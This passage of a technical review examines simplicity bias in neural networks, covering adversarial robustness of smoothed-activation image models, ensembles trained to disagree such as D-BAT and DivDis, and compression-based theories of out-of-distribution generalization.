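At a factor of 1.5, the transformer's accuracy rose by 10.8 points under PGD and by 1.4 to 4.4 points under the other gradient attacks, but fell by 2.0 points under Pixle. A factor of 1.2 lowered accuracy under FGSM by 5.1 points, so the trend was uneven. Chang and colleagues explain the gains with an older argument that resisting attacks requires more complicated class boundaries than classifying ordinary images.

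The gain under PGD is far too large to be sampling error, but it may reflect the attacks more than the networks. MI-FGSM reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 27.5% within the same limit on pixel changes, so the 41.2% under PGD overstates how many images are safe. BIM works much like PGD but left accuracy at 88.3%, which suggests that BIM's settings were too weak. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary CLIP model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The model's accuracy on another dataset fell to 0% with pixel changes only about half as large.

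Weak attacks are a problem here because some changes to a network hide useful gradients from the attacker without making the network safer. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, note that this effect, called gradient masking, inflated the results of many proposed defences. A smoother activation may instead give the attacker better gradients, in which case the smoothed ResNets would look more vulnerable partly because the attacks on them are better. However, both ResNets also did worst at β = 0.7 under Pixle, an attack that uses no gradients, which suggests that better gradients are not the whole explanation.

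### Transferred attacks

In a transferred attack, the attacker designs altered images on one network and uses them against another. Chang and colleagues smoothed the first network and left the second unchanged. When they designed PGD attacks on ResNet-50, the accuracy of ResNet-101 was 55.3% with β = 1, 54.8% with 0.9, 54.4% with 0.8 and 53.5% with 0.7. When they designed the attacks on ResNet-101, the accuracy of ResNet-50 at the same β values was 53.9%, 54.4%, 53.0% and 52.8%. FGSM attacks gave similarly small differences.

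Smoother networks therefore produced attacks that were one to two points more effective. Better gradients would have this effect, though Chang and colleagues attribute it to changes that transfer more easily between networks. In their introduction, they describe the result as simpler models being more robust to transferred attacks. But every attack targeted the same network, so the test doesn't measure how simplicity affects a network's own resistance.

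### Other tests on pretrained models

Hu and Balestriero applied the smoothed ReLU to networks pretrained on ImageNet, and to Swin transformers in which they replaced GELU with ReLU. To use the networks on new datasets, they kept the pretrained weights and trained only a new linear classifier. Smoothing improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases for three ResNets and in all 18 cases for two Swin transformers. The best β averaged 0.80 for ResNet-18, 0.93 for ResNet-50 and 0.95 for ResNet-152, so the larger ResNets needed less smoothing. They averaged three runs, but they chose β from 50 values by accuracy on the test set, which exaggerates the gains. They did not try to make any network more complex.

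*Curvature Tuning* reports the opposite effect from Chang and colleagues on direct attacks. Under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, smoothing raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 10.1% to 14.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.3% to 9.3% on ImageNet. The published version reports relative improvements of over 1,000% under such attacks, but when the baseline is as low as 0.3%, even a few percentage points are a large relative gain.

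The amount of smoothing may explain part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues trained networks on attacked images, using activation functions that differed in curvature (the largest second derivative). Accuracy under AutoAttack rose with curvature, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. For the smoothed ReLU, this range corresponds to β between about 0.91 and 0.96. Hu and Balestriero's best β values under these attacks were between 0.89 and 0.99, while Chang and colleagues saw the largest losses at 0.8 and 0.7. ResNet-101 even resisted all four gradient attacks slightly better at 0.9 than at 1. The match is only suggestive, because Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and, unlike the other two groups, trained their networks to resist attacks.

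Nie and colleagues found a different relationship between frequency and robustness in CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images to make them robust. The first layer of such a model amplified low frequencies and suppressed high ones. Putting only this layer into ordinary CLIP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0%, and adding the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) helps explain this by showing that attacks on CLIP limited to low frequencies needed pixel changes of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency changes of 2/255.

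These robust models resist attacks by using less fine detail, so they would count as simpler under the frequency ratio. They also lose accuracy on ordinary images. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), fine-tuning on attacked images lowers CLIP's sensitivity to pixel changes by orders of magnitude and makes the image encoder less expressive. When Nie and colleagues replaced the early layers of ordinary CLIP with robust ones step by step, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell as resistance to attacks rose.

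## Ensembles whose members are forced to disagree

The interventions so far changed a single network. Another way to avoid the simplest solution is to train several networks and reward them for differing. An ordinary ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random weights, but these networks often learn the same features. In one test in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, 32 networks trained on pictures with four equally predictive parts, and all of them used only the easiest part.

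### Penalizing aligned gradients

The method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* trains n small classifiers g₁, …, gₙ on the same features and minimizes

Σ_i L_train(g_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇g_i(h_k) · ∇g_j(h_k),

where h_k contains the features of training example k, ∇g_i is the gradient of classifier i's highest class score with respect to those features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large positive product means that the same change in the features raises both scores, so the two classifiers probably rely on the same information.

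Suppose there are two features, and the training examples are (1, 1) with the label 1 and (−1, −1) with the label −1. If both classifiers compute the score x₁, their gradients are both (1, 0) and the product is 1. If one of them switches to x₂, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the product falls to 0, while both still fit the data. They now give opposite answers on (1, −1), although the penalty used only the training examples. More generally, near a training example,

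g_i(h) ≈ g_i(h_k) + (h − h_k) · ∇g_i(h_k).

The training loss makes the first term the same for every classifier, but the penalty makes their gradients differ. Their predictions therefore diverge as h moves away from the training data.

The argument that forcing members to disagree raises complexity assumes that ordinary training finds the simplest function that fits the data. Any other function that fits must then be more complex, so a classifier pushed away from the ordinary solution can only become more complex. Here, a function is simple if the boundary it draws between the classes has few straight pieces.

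The four-part pictures are collages for a two-class task. Each contains a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), a piece of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a vehicle (CIFAR-10). All four parts predict the label in training, but only one does in each test set. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test set, where chance is 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
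|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested part predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

With the penalty, some networks learned parts that ordinary training ignored. Neither a Jacobian penalty nor dropout had this effect, and networks trained with dropout never exceeded 55% accuracy on the three harder parts. But even the network that read digits best lost about four points. A network that reads only the house number would also score only about 80% on familiar collages, where an ordinary network gets almost everything right.

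### Disagreeing on unlabelled data

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, compare the members' predictions instead of their gradients. Their method, D-BAT, needs a set of unlabelled inputs that differ from the training data. It trains a first network h₁ in the usual way, then trains a second network h₂ to minimize

L_train(h₂) + α × average of −log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)),

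where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the networks give to classes 0 and 1, and the average covers the unlabelled inputs. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If h₁ gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and h₂ does the same, the input costs 3.92. If h₂ gives class 1 a probability of 0.01, it costs 0.02. With more than two classes, the method compares one network's predicted class with all the others combined.

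In the three-bit toy task, the training inputs are 000, 010, 101 and 111, and ordinary training might find the function that copies the first bit. If the unlabelled inputs are the other four, h₂ can disagree with that function on all of them only by outputting 1 on 001 and 011 and 0 on 100 and 110, so it copies the last bit. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two features, such as colour and shape, that always match in training and never match in the unlabelled data.

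A large network can also satisfy the objective without learning a new feature. If it can distinguish unlabelled inputs from training inputs, it can make the usual prediction on training inputs and the opposite prediction on the rest. Pagliardini and colleagues found that larger networks needed a smaller α, and they suggest this shortcut as a reason.

### Statistically independent heads

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, also use unlabelled data from the shifted source, but they ask for independence rather than disagreement. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads, and minimizes

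Σ_i L_train(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p).

The mutual information I(f_i, f_j) measures how much one head's predictions reveal about the other's on the unlabelled data:

I(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of inputs to which head i gives label a and head j gives label b. The last term of the objective keeps each head's mix of labels p_i close to an expected mix p. Without it, a head could become independent by giving every unlabelled input the same label.

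Suppose two heads each assign half of the unlabelled inputs to each of two classes. The mutual information between their predictions is 0 if they agree on half of the inputs, independently of the label, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they always agree or always disagree. Lee and colleagues want constant disagreement to give the same value as constant agreement, because a head that reverses another head's answers still relies on the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues consider this a flaw, because two heads that use different features can also give opposite answers on every unlabelled input.

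To select one head after training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how strongly the heads disagree, obtains the correct labels for the top-ranked ones, and keeps the head that gets the most right. The experiments usually used 16 labels for two heads, though a single label was sometimes enough.

### Average member, combined vote and best member

The average accuracy of an ensemble's members, the accuracy of their combined prediction, and the accuracy of the best member can all differ. Picking the best member for shifted data requires extra information, because accuracy on familiar data doesn't show which member relies on a spurious feature.

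Ensemble members can differ greatly in accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT to train two networks on digits whose colour always matched the label, then tested them on digits with random colours. The better network scored 90.2%, while an ordinary network scored 12.3%. D-BAT trains its first network in the ordinary way, so the pair's average accuracy was probably only about 51%.

The table compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles trained to disagree. All values are percent accuracy on shifted data.

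| Dataset and method | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: combined | Ordinary: best | Disagreeing: average | Disagreeing: combined | Disagreeing: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, gradient penalty | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | – | 85.8 | 86.0 | – | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | – | 52.0 | 50.4 | – | 52.7 | 51.1 |
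| Camelyon17, D-BAT | – | 80.9 | 80.3 | – | 91.9 | 93.1 |

BAR contains photographs of six activities in unfamiliar places, such as ice climbing when the training pictures show rock climbing. PACS tests networks on a visual style missing from training, and its values are averages over four styles. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds. Office-Home contains everyday objects, with product pictures and clip art for training and ordinary photographs for testing. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. The gradient-penalty ensembles had 64 members, and the D-BAT ensembles had two.

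The gradient penalty raised the accuracy of the average member on both BAR and PACS. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* attributes this to more complex functions happening to do better on these datasets, and warns that the benefit is not universal. On PACS, the combined prediction of the 64 members was slightly less accurate than the average member.

The best-member values for the gradient penalty are optimistic, because the experimenters used the test labels to pick the member and to set the penalty's strength. They also used test labels to pick the best members of the ordinary ensembles, but the penalty spreads the members' accuracies further apart in both directions, which by itself makes the best of 64 look better. They then tested the members selected on PACS on a different dataset, where the task was to detect horses and people. The score was 79.7 with the penalty and 74.6 without it, on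 a scale where 50 is chance, so the gain is probably not due only to lucky selection.

Another comparison on BAR weakens the case that the gains come from complexity. When 64 networks were trained with an ordinary Jacobian penalty, which lowers input sensitivity, they averaged 63.7% accuracy individually and reached 64.5% combined. The best member reached 67.0%, only 0.1 points below the best member of the disagreeing ensemble.

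D-BAT had another advantage over the ordinary ensembles in the table because only D-BAT trained on unlabelled images from the test source. With unlabelled images from another source, D-BAT still improved accuracy on Camelyon17, but by less. Its best member scored 88.8% and the combined prediction 85.9%. On Office-Home, also with images from another source, the best member scored 51.7% with or without D-BAT.

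The main DivDis results are for the selected head. In Lee and colleagues' tests on data where the spurious feature predicted every training label, DivDis with 4 labelled target images did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. They also report a gain of over 15% on Waterbirds in worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. These results show that a useful head existed and could be found with a few labels, but not that the heads were accurate on average.

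Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to unlabelled test images, usually by making its predictions more confident. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of an existing method on blurred photographs. The networks ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the network at once, add terms that push the copies' gradients or predictions apart, and use the combined prediction.

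Shamsi and colleagues report gains of 2–3% over earlier methods when only one image arrives at a time. In that setting, an ensemble without a disagreement term already improved a vision transformer by 2.2 percentage points on average. Much of the gain seems to come from ordinary averaging, although they found further improvements from disagreement.

### Losses on familiar data

Forcing members to disagree lowered accuracy slightly in the one direct comparison on familiar photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and used the other five classes as unlabelled data. The ensemble trained to disagree, using D-BAT, had a combined accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 92% for an ordinary ensemble. They do not report the accuracy of individual members.

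An ensemble member can lose accuracy on familiar data because it stopped using a spurious feature. If nearly all the birds in a dataset appear against blue sky, the sky may be a more reliable clue than the bird's shape, which is sometimes hard to see. A network that relies on shape will then make more errors on familiar pictures and fewer on birds against other backgrounds. Such a loss doesn't mean the network learned an irregular function.

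The usual case for diversity comes from an identity for squared error. If the members predict f₁, …, fₙ, their average is f̄ and the correct value is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. For example, if y = 1 and two members predict 0.6 and 1.2, their average error is 0.10 and their spread is 0.09, so the ensemble's error is 0.01. More spread helps only if it raises the members' average error by a smaller amount. When all the members are right about an input, forcing one to change its answer can only add an error.

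Giving up some accuracy in an ensemble's members to gain diversity seems to be a bad trade for large networks. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers and found that methods that make this trade could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity often didn't harm the ensembles of large networks. These results are about combined predictions, so they don't contradict the finding that one member of a diverse ensemble can do much better after a distribution shift.

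A different problem appears when all members train together to minimize only the error of their combined prediction. If the correct value is 1, two members that predict 5 and −3 have a perfect average, although each is wrong by 4. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that joint training artificially inflates diversity in this way. The members' errors cancel on the training data but not on new data, so the ensemble generalizes worse. The three methods above avoid this problem because each member must fit the training labels by itself.

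### Dependence on the unlabelled data

The accuracy of a disagreeing member depends heavily on the ordinary member's accuracy on the unlabelled inputs, a. If there are two equally common classes and the ordinary member predicts each of them half the time, a member that always disagrees with it has an accuracy of 1 − a. An independent member agrees with the ordinary member on half of the inputs, so its accuracy is at most the smaller of 0.5 + a and 1.5 − a.

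| Ordinary member | Member that always disagrees | Independent member, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 60% |

These values assume that training fully enforces the objective, but in practice fitting the training labels works against it. They still show why a member can lose accuracy without becoming more complex. If the ordinary member is correct on 90% of the unlabelled inputs, strong disagreement forces the other member into errors. Pagliardini and colleagues warn of this, and their best α on Camelyon17 was only one millionth.

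Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested this dependence with pictures that combine a digit with a car or a truck. The digit always matched the vehicle in the training data, and the researchers varied how often it matched in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the digit never matched, and DivDis when it matched half the time. Moving away from the best mix lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and tuning the strength of the disagreement term did not recover the loss.

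The differences were smaller in a test on portraits, where the task was to recognize hair colour and gender was the spurious feature. The table gives average accuracy for D-BAT and for a version of DivDis that also trains its members one after the other.

| Unlabelled portraits in which gender matches the label | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Half | 82.8% | 86.1% |
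| All | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its expected mix, but when gender never matched the label, the two were about equally accurate. Both did much worse when gender always matched the label, since the unlabelled data then contain no examples that separate the spurious feature from the true one.

The three-bit task has the same structure. If the unlabelled inputs are all eight strings, including those used for training, a member with balanced outputs that fits the labels and is independent of the first-bit function must copy the last bit. If the unlabelled inputs are only the four strings whose first and last bits differ, the same conditions allow four functions. These include the majority of the three bits and the irregular function 01001101, but not the functions that copy the first or last bit. All four score equally on the objective, so which one the network learns depends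 on its own bias.

### Dependence on the architecture

That need for a bias is general, because disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a good member, however many members there are. Benoit and colleagues prove that for N test inputs there can be 2N − 1 members that pairwise agree on at most half of the inputs, although none is right on more than half. For example, with two test inputs and the correct labels 00, the members could output 01, 10 and 11. Any two agree on at most one input, and none gets both right.

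In practice, the missing bias comes from the architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues tried several pretrained networks on Office-Home and on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted every training label. The best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. Adding members did not close the gap. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy with the second-best network was 57.1% with either two or five members.

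The best architecture can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and selected training images on which two spurious labellings matched the correct one. A fully connected network tended to learn one of these spurious labellings and a ResNet-18 the other. The researchers then trained both networks with D-BAT on two sets of unlabelled images.

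| Unlabelled images always contradict | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling that the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The labelling that the ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training images were the same throughout. D-BAT worked when the unlabelled images contradicted what the first ensemble member had learned, but its accuracy was close to chance (50%) when they did not.

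### Whether the members are more complex

The accuracy results are weak evidence about simplicity unless the disagreeing members are more complex. Benoit and colleagues provide indirect evidence that they are not, using the agreement score. They take the labels a member gives to a set of images, train two new networks on those labels from different random weights, and measure how often the new networks agree on other images. A high score means the labelling suits the bias of that kind of network.

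| Source of the labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, fully connected network | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Random labels outside the training set | 0.63 | – | – | 0.55 |
| D-BAT member | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DivDis member | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The disagreeing members' labels suited the networks about as well as the correct labels did, and often better. Yet these members were only 56% to 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, where chance is 50%, and 25% to 29% accurate on the hardest group in Waterbirds. They had apparently moved from one function that suits the network to another that is wrong but also suits it, so their errors are weak evidence that complexity harms accuracy.

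The agreement score does not measure complexity, however, because a network whose architecture favours high frequencies might learn a complex function consistently and score high. Fourier complexity, LZ complexity or a scale-free measure of sensitivity would measure complexity more directly, but neither *Evading the Simplicity Bias* nor Pagliardini and colleagues report any of these for their ensemble members. They infer complexity from which part of a picture a network uses, or from the shape of the decision boundary in two dimensions.

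When a network relies on a harder part of a picture, that suggests it has learned a more complex function. In the collages, ordinary networks relied on the part that was easiest to learn, and the gradient penalty led some networks to rely on the vehicle, which was the hardest. But the penalty can also shrink the gradients, which lowers input sensitivity. The toy functions show a similar ambiguity. Copying the last bit instead of the first leaves LZ complexity unchanged, while the irregular function that independence allows has higher LZ complexity.

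Whether the networks are trained together or one after the other may also matter. In a two-dimensional task, Pagliardini and colleagues obtained two simple boundaries by training one network after the other. When they trained both together, the boundaries looked more complex and neither was the simplest one. They therefore recommend sequential training, which keeps the simplest solution available in case it is the right one. Their stated aim is a set of diverse but still simple functions.

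*Evading the Simplicity Bias* reports the opposite result with the gradient penalty. When the networks were trained one after another, each differed only slightly from the last, for example by using another pixel of the same digit. They used different parts of the collage only when trained in parallel. Pagliardini and colleagues tried the parallel version with two classifiers on pairs of digits, and neither classifier learned either digit well at the setting that best balanced the two. They suggest that more classifiers might have helped, since two networks can have perpendicular gradients in many ways while still using the same information.

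## Why a more complex solution can fail under distribution shift

Ensembles trained to disagree sometimes did better on shifted data because one member stopped using a simple spurious feature. But a spurious feature can also be complex, and then a simplicity bias keeps the network from using it. Marty and colleagues, who model learning as compression, find that which case arises depends on the amount of training data.

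### Two thresholds in the amount of data

Suppose a sender has to transmit N labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a model that predicts the labels and then encode the labels with its help. A label to which the model gives the probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for p = 0.99. Apart from a constant that is the same for every model, the expected total is

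L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is its excess cost per label, compared with the best possible predictions. The idealized learner ends up with the model that has the lowest total. L counts once and D counts for every label, so simple models have the advantage when N is small.

Marty and colleagues assume that the training data come from a mixture of environments, such as photographs taken in different places, and that the mixture changes at test time. They compare three models:

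- The spurious model uses an easily read feature, such as the background, that matches the label in most of the training data. It has a low L and a high D.
- The robust model uses only features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere, such as the shape of a bird. Both its costs are moderate.
- The environment-reading model, which Marty and colleagues call Bayes-optimal, also infers from the input which environment it came from and uses whatever predicts the label there. It has the highest L and the lowest D, but it can fail in an environment that was missing from the training data.

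The robust model has the lowest total when N lies between

N_min = (L_robust − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust) and

N_max = (L_environment − L_robust) / (D_robust − D_environment),

provided that N_min is below N_max.

To use invented numbers, suppose the spurious, robust and environment-reading models take 100, 500 and 2,500 bits to encode and have excesses of 0.2, 0.05 and 0 bits per label. Then N_min = 400/0.15, or about 2,667 examples, and N_max = 2,000/0.05 = 40,000.

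Marty and colleagues don't consider the effect of weakening the simplicity bias. One way to model this is to multiply every L in their formula by the same factor c, which makes the total c × L + N × D. With c = 0.1, the robust model has the lowest total from about 267 to 4,000 examples. The table shows the totals in bits.

| Model | 1,000 examples, c = 1 | 1,000 examples, c = 0.1 | 10,000 examples, c = 1 | 10,000 examples, c = 0.1 |
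|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | **300** | 210 | 2,100 | 2,010 |
| Robust | 550 | **100** | **1,000** | 550 |
| Environment-reading | 2,500 | 250 | 2,500 | **250** |

With 10,000 examples, weakening the simplicity bias replaces the robust model with the one that uses cues from the environment. Predictions on familiar data improve by 0.05 bits per label, but those cues may be missing or misleading after a shift. With 1,000 examples, the same change replaces the spurious model with the robust one, which improves predictions on both familiar and shifted data.

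| Training examples | Model with c = 1 | Model with c = 0.1 | Likely effect on OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 267 | Spurious | Spurious | None |
| 267 to 2,667 | Spurious | Robust | Gain |
| 2,667 to 4,000 | Robust | Robust | None |
| 4,000 to 40,000 | Robust | Environment-reading | Loss |
| Above 40,000 | Environment-reading | Environment-reading | None |

The same intervention can therefore raise OOD accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending only on the size of the training set. This could be one reason accuracy on shifted photographs changed so little when Chang and colleagues raised the complexity of a CLIP transformer, but nobody has measured the costs of the competing solutions in that case.

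Scaling every model's complexity by the same factor is a strong simplification, since a new activation function might make some features much easier to learn and others harder. Pretraining is an example of an uneven change. Marty and colleagues suggest that it lowers the complexity of the robust model, because the network has already learned much of the structure that model needs. If pretraining lowered only the robust model's complexity in the example, from 500 to 150 bits, the robust range would widen at both ends, to between 333 and 47,000 examples. A common factor only shifts the range, keeping N_max at 15 times N_min.

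### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the two thresholds on EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST with 280,000 handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. In one environment, images with label 0 were green and those with label 1 were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, 75% of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels. The digit predicted all of them. As expected, networks trained on few images relied mainly on colour, and networks trained on many relied on the digit. With the smallest training sets, the networks could memorize the examples.

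The second experiment tested the upper threshold. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the images, so a network that used only the digit could reach at most 85% accuracy. They then replaced the rightmost column of pixels with a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each environment had its own bank of 50 patterns.

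A network that memorizes all 100 patterns can identify which environment an image comes from and then use the colour to determine its label, even if the label was flipped. It can reach 100% accuracy on familiar images. If the two banks were swapped, it would get every label wrong, while a network that used only the digit would still score 85%.

The networks relied on the digit most when trained on an intermediate amount of data. With more data, they switched to the watermark, which made them more accurate on familiar images but less robust. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting training data can act as regularization.

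They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. The networks switched from one feature to another close to the training set size that the formula predicted. In further runs, they varied the reliability of the colour and the digit, and the number of watermarks. Across these runs, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But the networks switched gradually, whereas the idealized learner drops one feature completely and adopts another.

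The agreement is less surprising in view of how Marty and colleagues estimated L. They used prequential coding, which trains a network on the first examples, records its loss on the next ones, and repeats this with more and more data. The model's cost is the total loss above the final level:

L ≈ Σ [loss on example i − final loss].

If a network guesses between two labels for the first 100 examples and makes no errors afterwards, the model takes 100 bits to describe. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples, so it would be unsurprising for the network to use that feature when examples are scarce. The test is still somewhat informative, because the researchers measured the bits needed for each feature on data where only that feature was useful, then predicted what would happen when the data had several useful features.

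*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss used to train models that learn from examples in their input is equivalent to a prequential code length. Prequential code length measures ease of learning, so it may disagree with LZ or Fourier complexity.

All the networks had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, so the experiments did not test a weaker simplicity bias. They are indirectly relevant to it because

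c × L + N × D = c × [L + (N/c) × D].

Dividing every model's complexity penalty by ten affects the choice of model in the same way as using ten times more data. If the extended formula is right, a network with a weaker bias toward simplicity should therefore switch to the watermark with less data. Adding real data also reduces the influence of chance on what the network learns, which the formula leaves out.

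### When the true rule is the simplest one

The watermark improved predictions on the training data. In other cases, many models fit the training source equally well and differ only on shifted data. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. Their main assumption is that the true model is the simplest of the models that best fit the training source.

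The learner minimizes

average training loss + λ × R(β),

where β stands for the model's parameters, R is a measure of complexity such as the sum of the squared parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ge and colleagues assume that a shift changes which inputs are common but not how labels depend on inputs. They prove results for two situations.

In the constant-gap case, every wrong model that fits the training source is more complex than the true model by at least Δ. The excess loss on shifted data then falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. One term in the bound on this loss grows when the shifted data depend heavily on parameters that the training data barely determine, and the other is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it.

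In the vanishing-gap case, wrong models can be almost as simple as the true one, but only if their parameters are also almost the same. A model whose complexity exceeds the true model's by a small amount δ must have parameters within a distance δ^τ of the true ones, with τ at least 9. For δ = 0.5, that distance is at most about 0.002. The bound on the excess loss then falls roughly as 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)). With τ = 9, the exponent is about 0.93, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 12 times as much data, instead of 10 times.

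The proof for the constant gap also shows how a weaker preference for simplicity could cause errors after a shift. Chance can move a model's average training loss away from its expected value by at most a certain amount, called one unit here. It can therefore favour a wrong model over the true one by up to two units. Ge and colleagues set λ so that the true model's advantage in simplicity, λΔ, is eight units, which is more than enough to outweigh this. With a tenth of that penalty, the advantage is 0.8 units, and the proof no longer rules out choosing the wrong model. Both models have the same expected loss on familiar data, but the wrong one could do much worse on shifted data.

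The evidence for the main assumption comes from two small experiments. In the first, Ge and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on 200,000 pictures of circles. The circles varied between two sizes, two colours and two background colours, which made eight combinations. The training images covered only a basic combination and the three that differed from it in one respect, but the model also generated accurate images of the other four. Ge and colleagues did not measure the model's complexity, so the experiment does not show that simplicity caused this generalization.

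The second experiment did compare complexity, measured by the sum of squared weights. Ge and colleagues represented the eight combinations as the corners of a cube and trained a small ReLU network to output its own input, using 400 examples near four of the corners. The network also gave roughly correct outputs near the other four, with mean squared errors between 0.004 and 0.016. They then trained other networks on the same task, but added 400 examples with wrong outputs near the other four corners. The wrong outputs were random points, outputs from other corners, or mixtures of the correct output and its mirror image. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights.

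The networks with wrong outputs had twice as many examples to fit, spread over twice as many corners, which alone could require larger weights. A fairer comparison would use networks trained on correct outputs at all eight corners. Ge and colleagues trained such networks as one end of their series of mixtures but don't discuss them separately. Weight size is also only a rough guide to a function's complexity. The true rule was also bound to be simple in this test, since copying the input is about as simple as a function can be.

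Ren and Sutherland's *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* shows that among one-to-one mappings, those that treat each attribute separately have the shortest descriptions. This theoretical result makes the assumption plausible for new combinations of familiar attributes, but not for every kind of shift.

If the assumption is false, the theory's guarantee no longer holds and the same penalty leads to the wrong model. Suppose that colour predicts every label in the training data and is simpler to read than the digit. The colour rule is then the simplest one that fits, so the learner will choose it no matter how many examples it is trained on. In the formula of Marty and colleagues, D_spurious and D_robust are equal here, so N_min is infinite. Multiplying every model's penalty by the same factor doesn't help, because the colour rule still has the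 smallest penalty. Only a change that affects the two rules differently can help, such as new training data in which colour and digit conflict, or a penalty on using the same features as another network.

### Losses on familiar data as well

In the experiments with tanh networks, a weaker simplicity bias increased errors on new examples from the same source as the training data. The extended compression formula can't produce this result, because whenever a smaller c changes which model has the lowest total, the new model has a lower D and therefore a lower expected loss on data from that source. In the theory of Ge and colleagues, the competing models all fit the training source equally well.

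Neither account covers a function that fits the training examples by luck and is wrong about other inputs from the same source. The compression formula uses the expected excess D, which a real learner can't observe. Ge and colleagues assume that the average training loss is close to its expected value for every setting of the parameters, which rules out lucky fits when the training set is large enough.

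Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a compression rule that does allow for luck. With m training examples, it minimizes approximately

c × (description length of the rule) + m × H(share of training errors),

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) gives the cost per label of listing the rule's exceptions. The factor c plays the same role as in the extended formula, but the second term now depends on the errors in the training sample.

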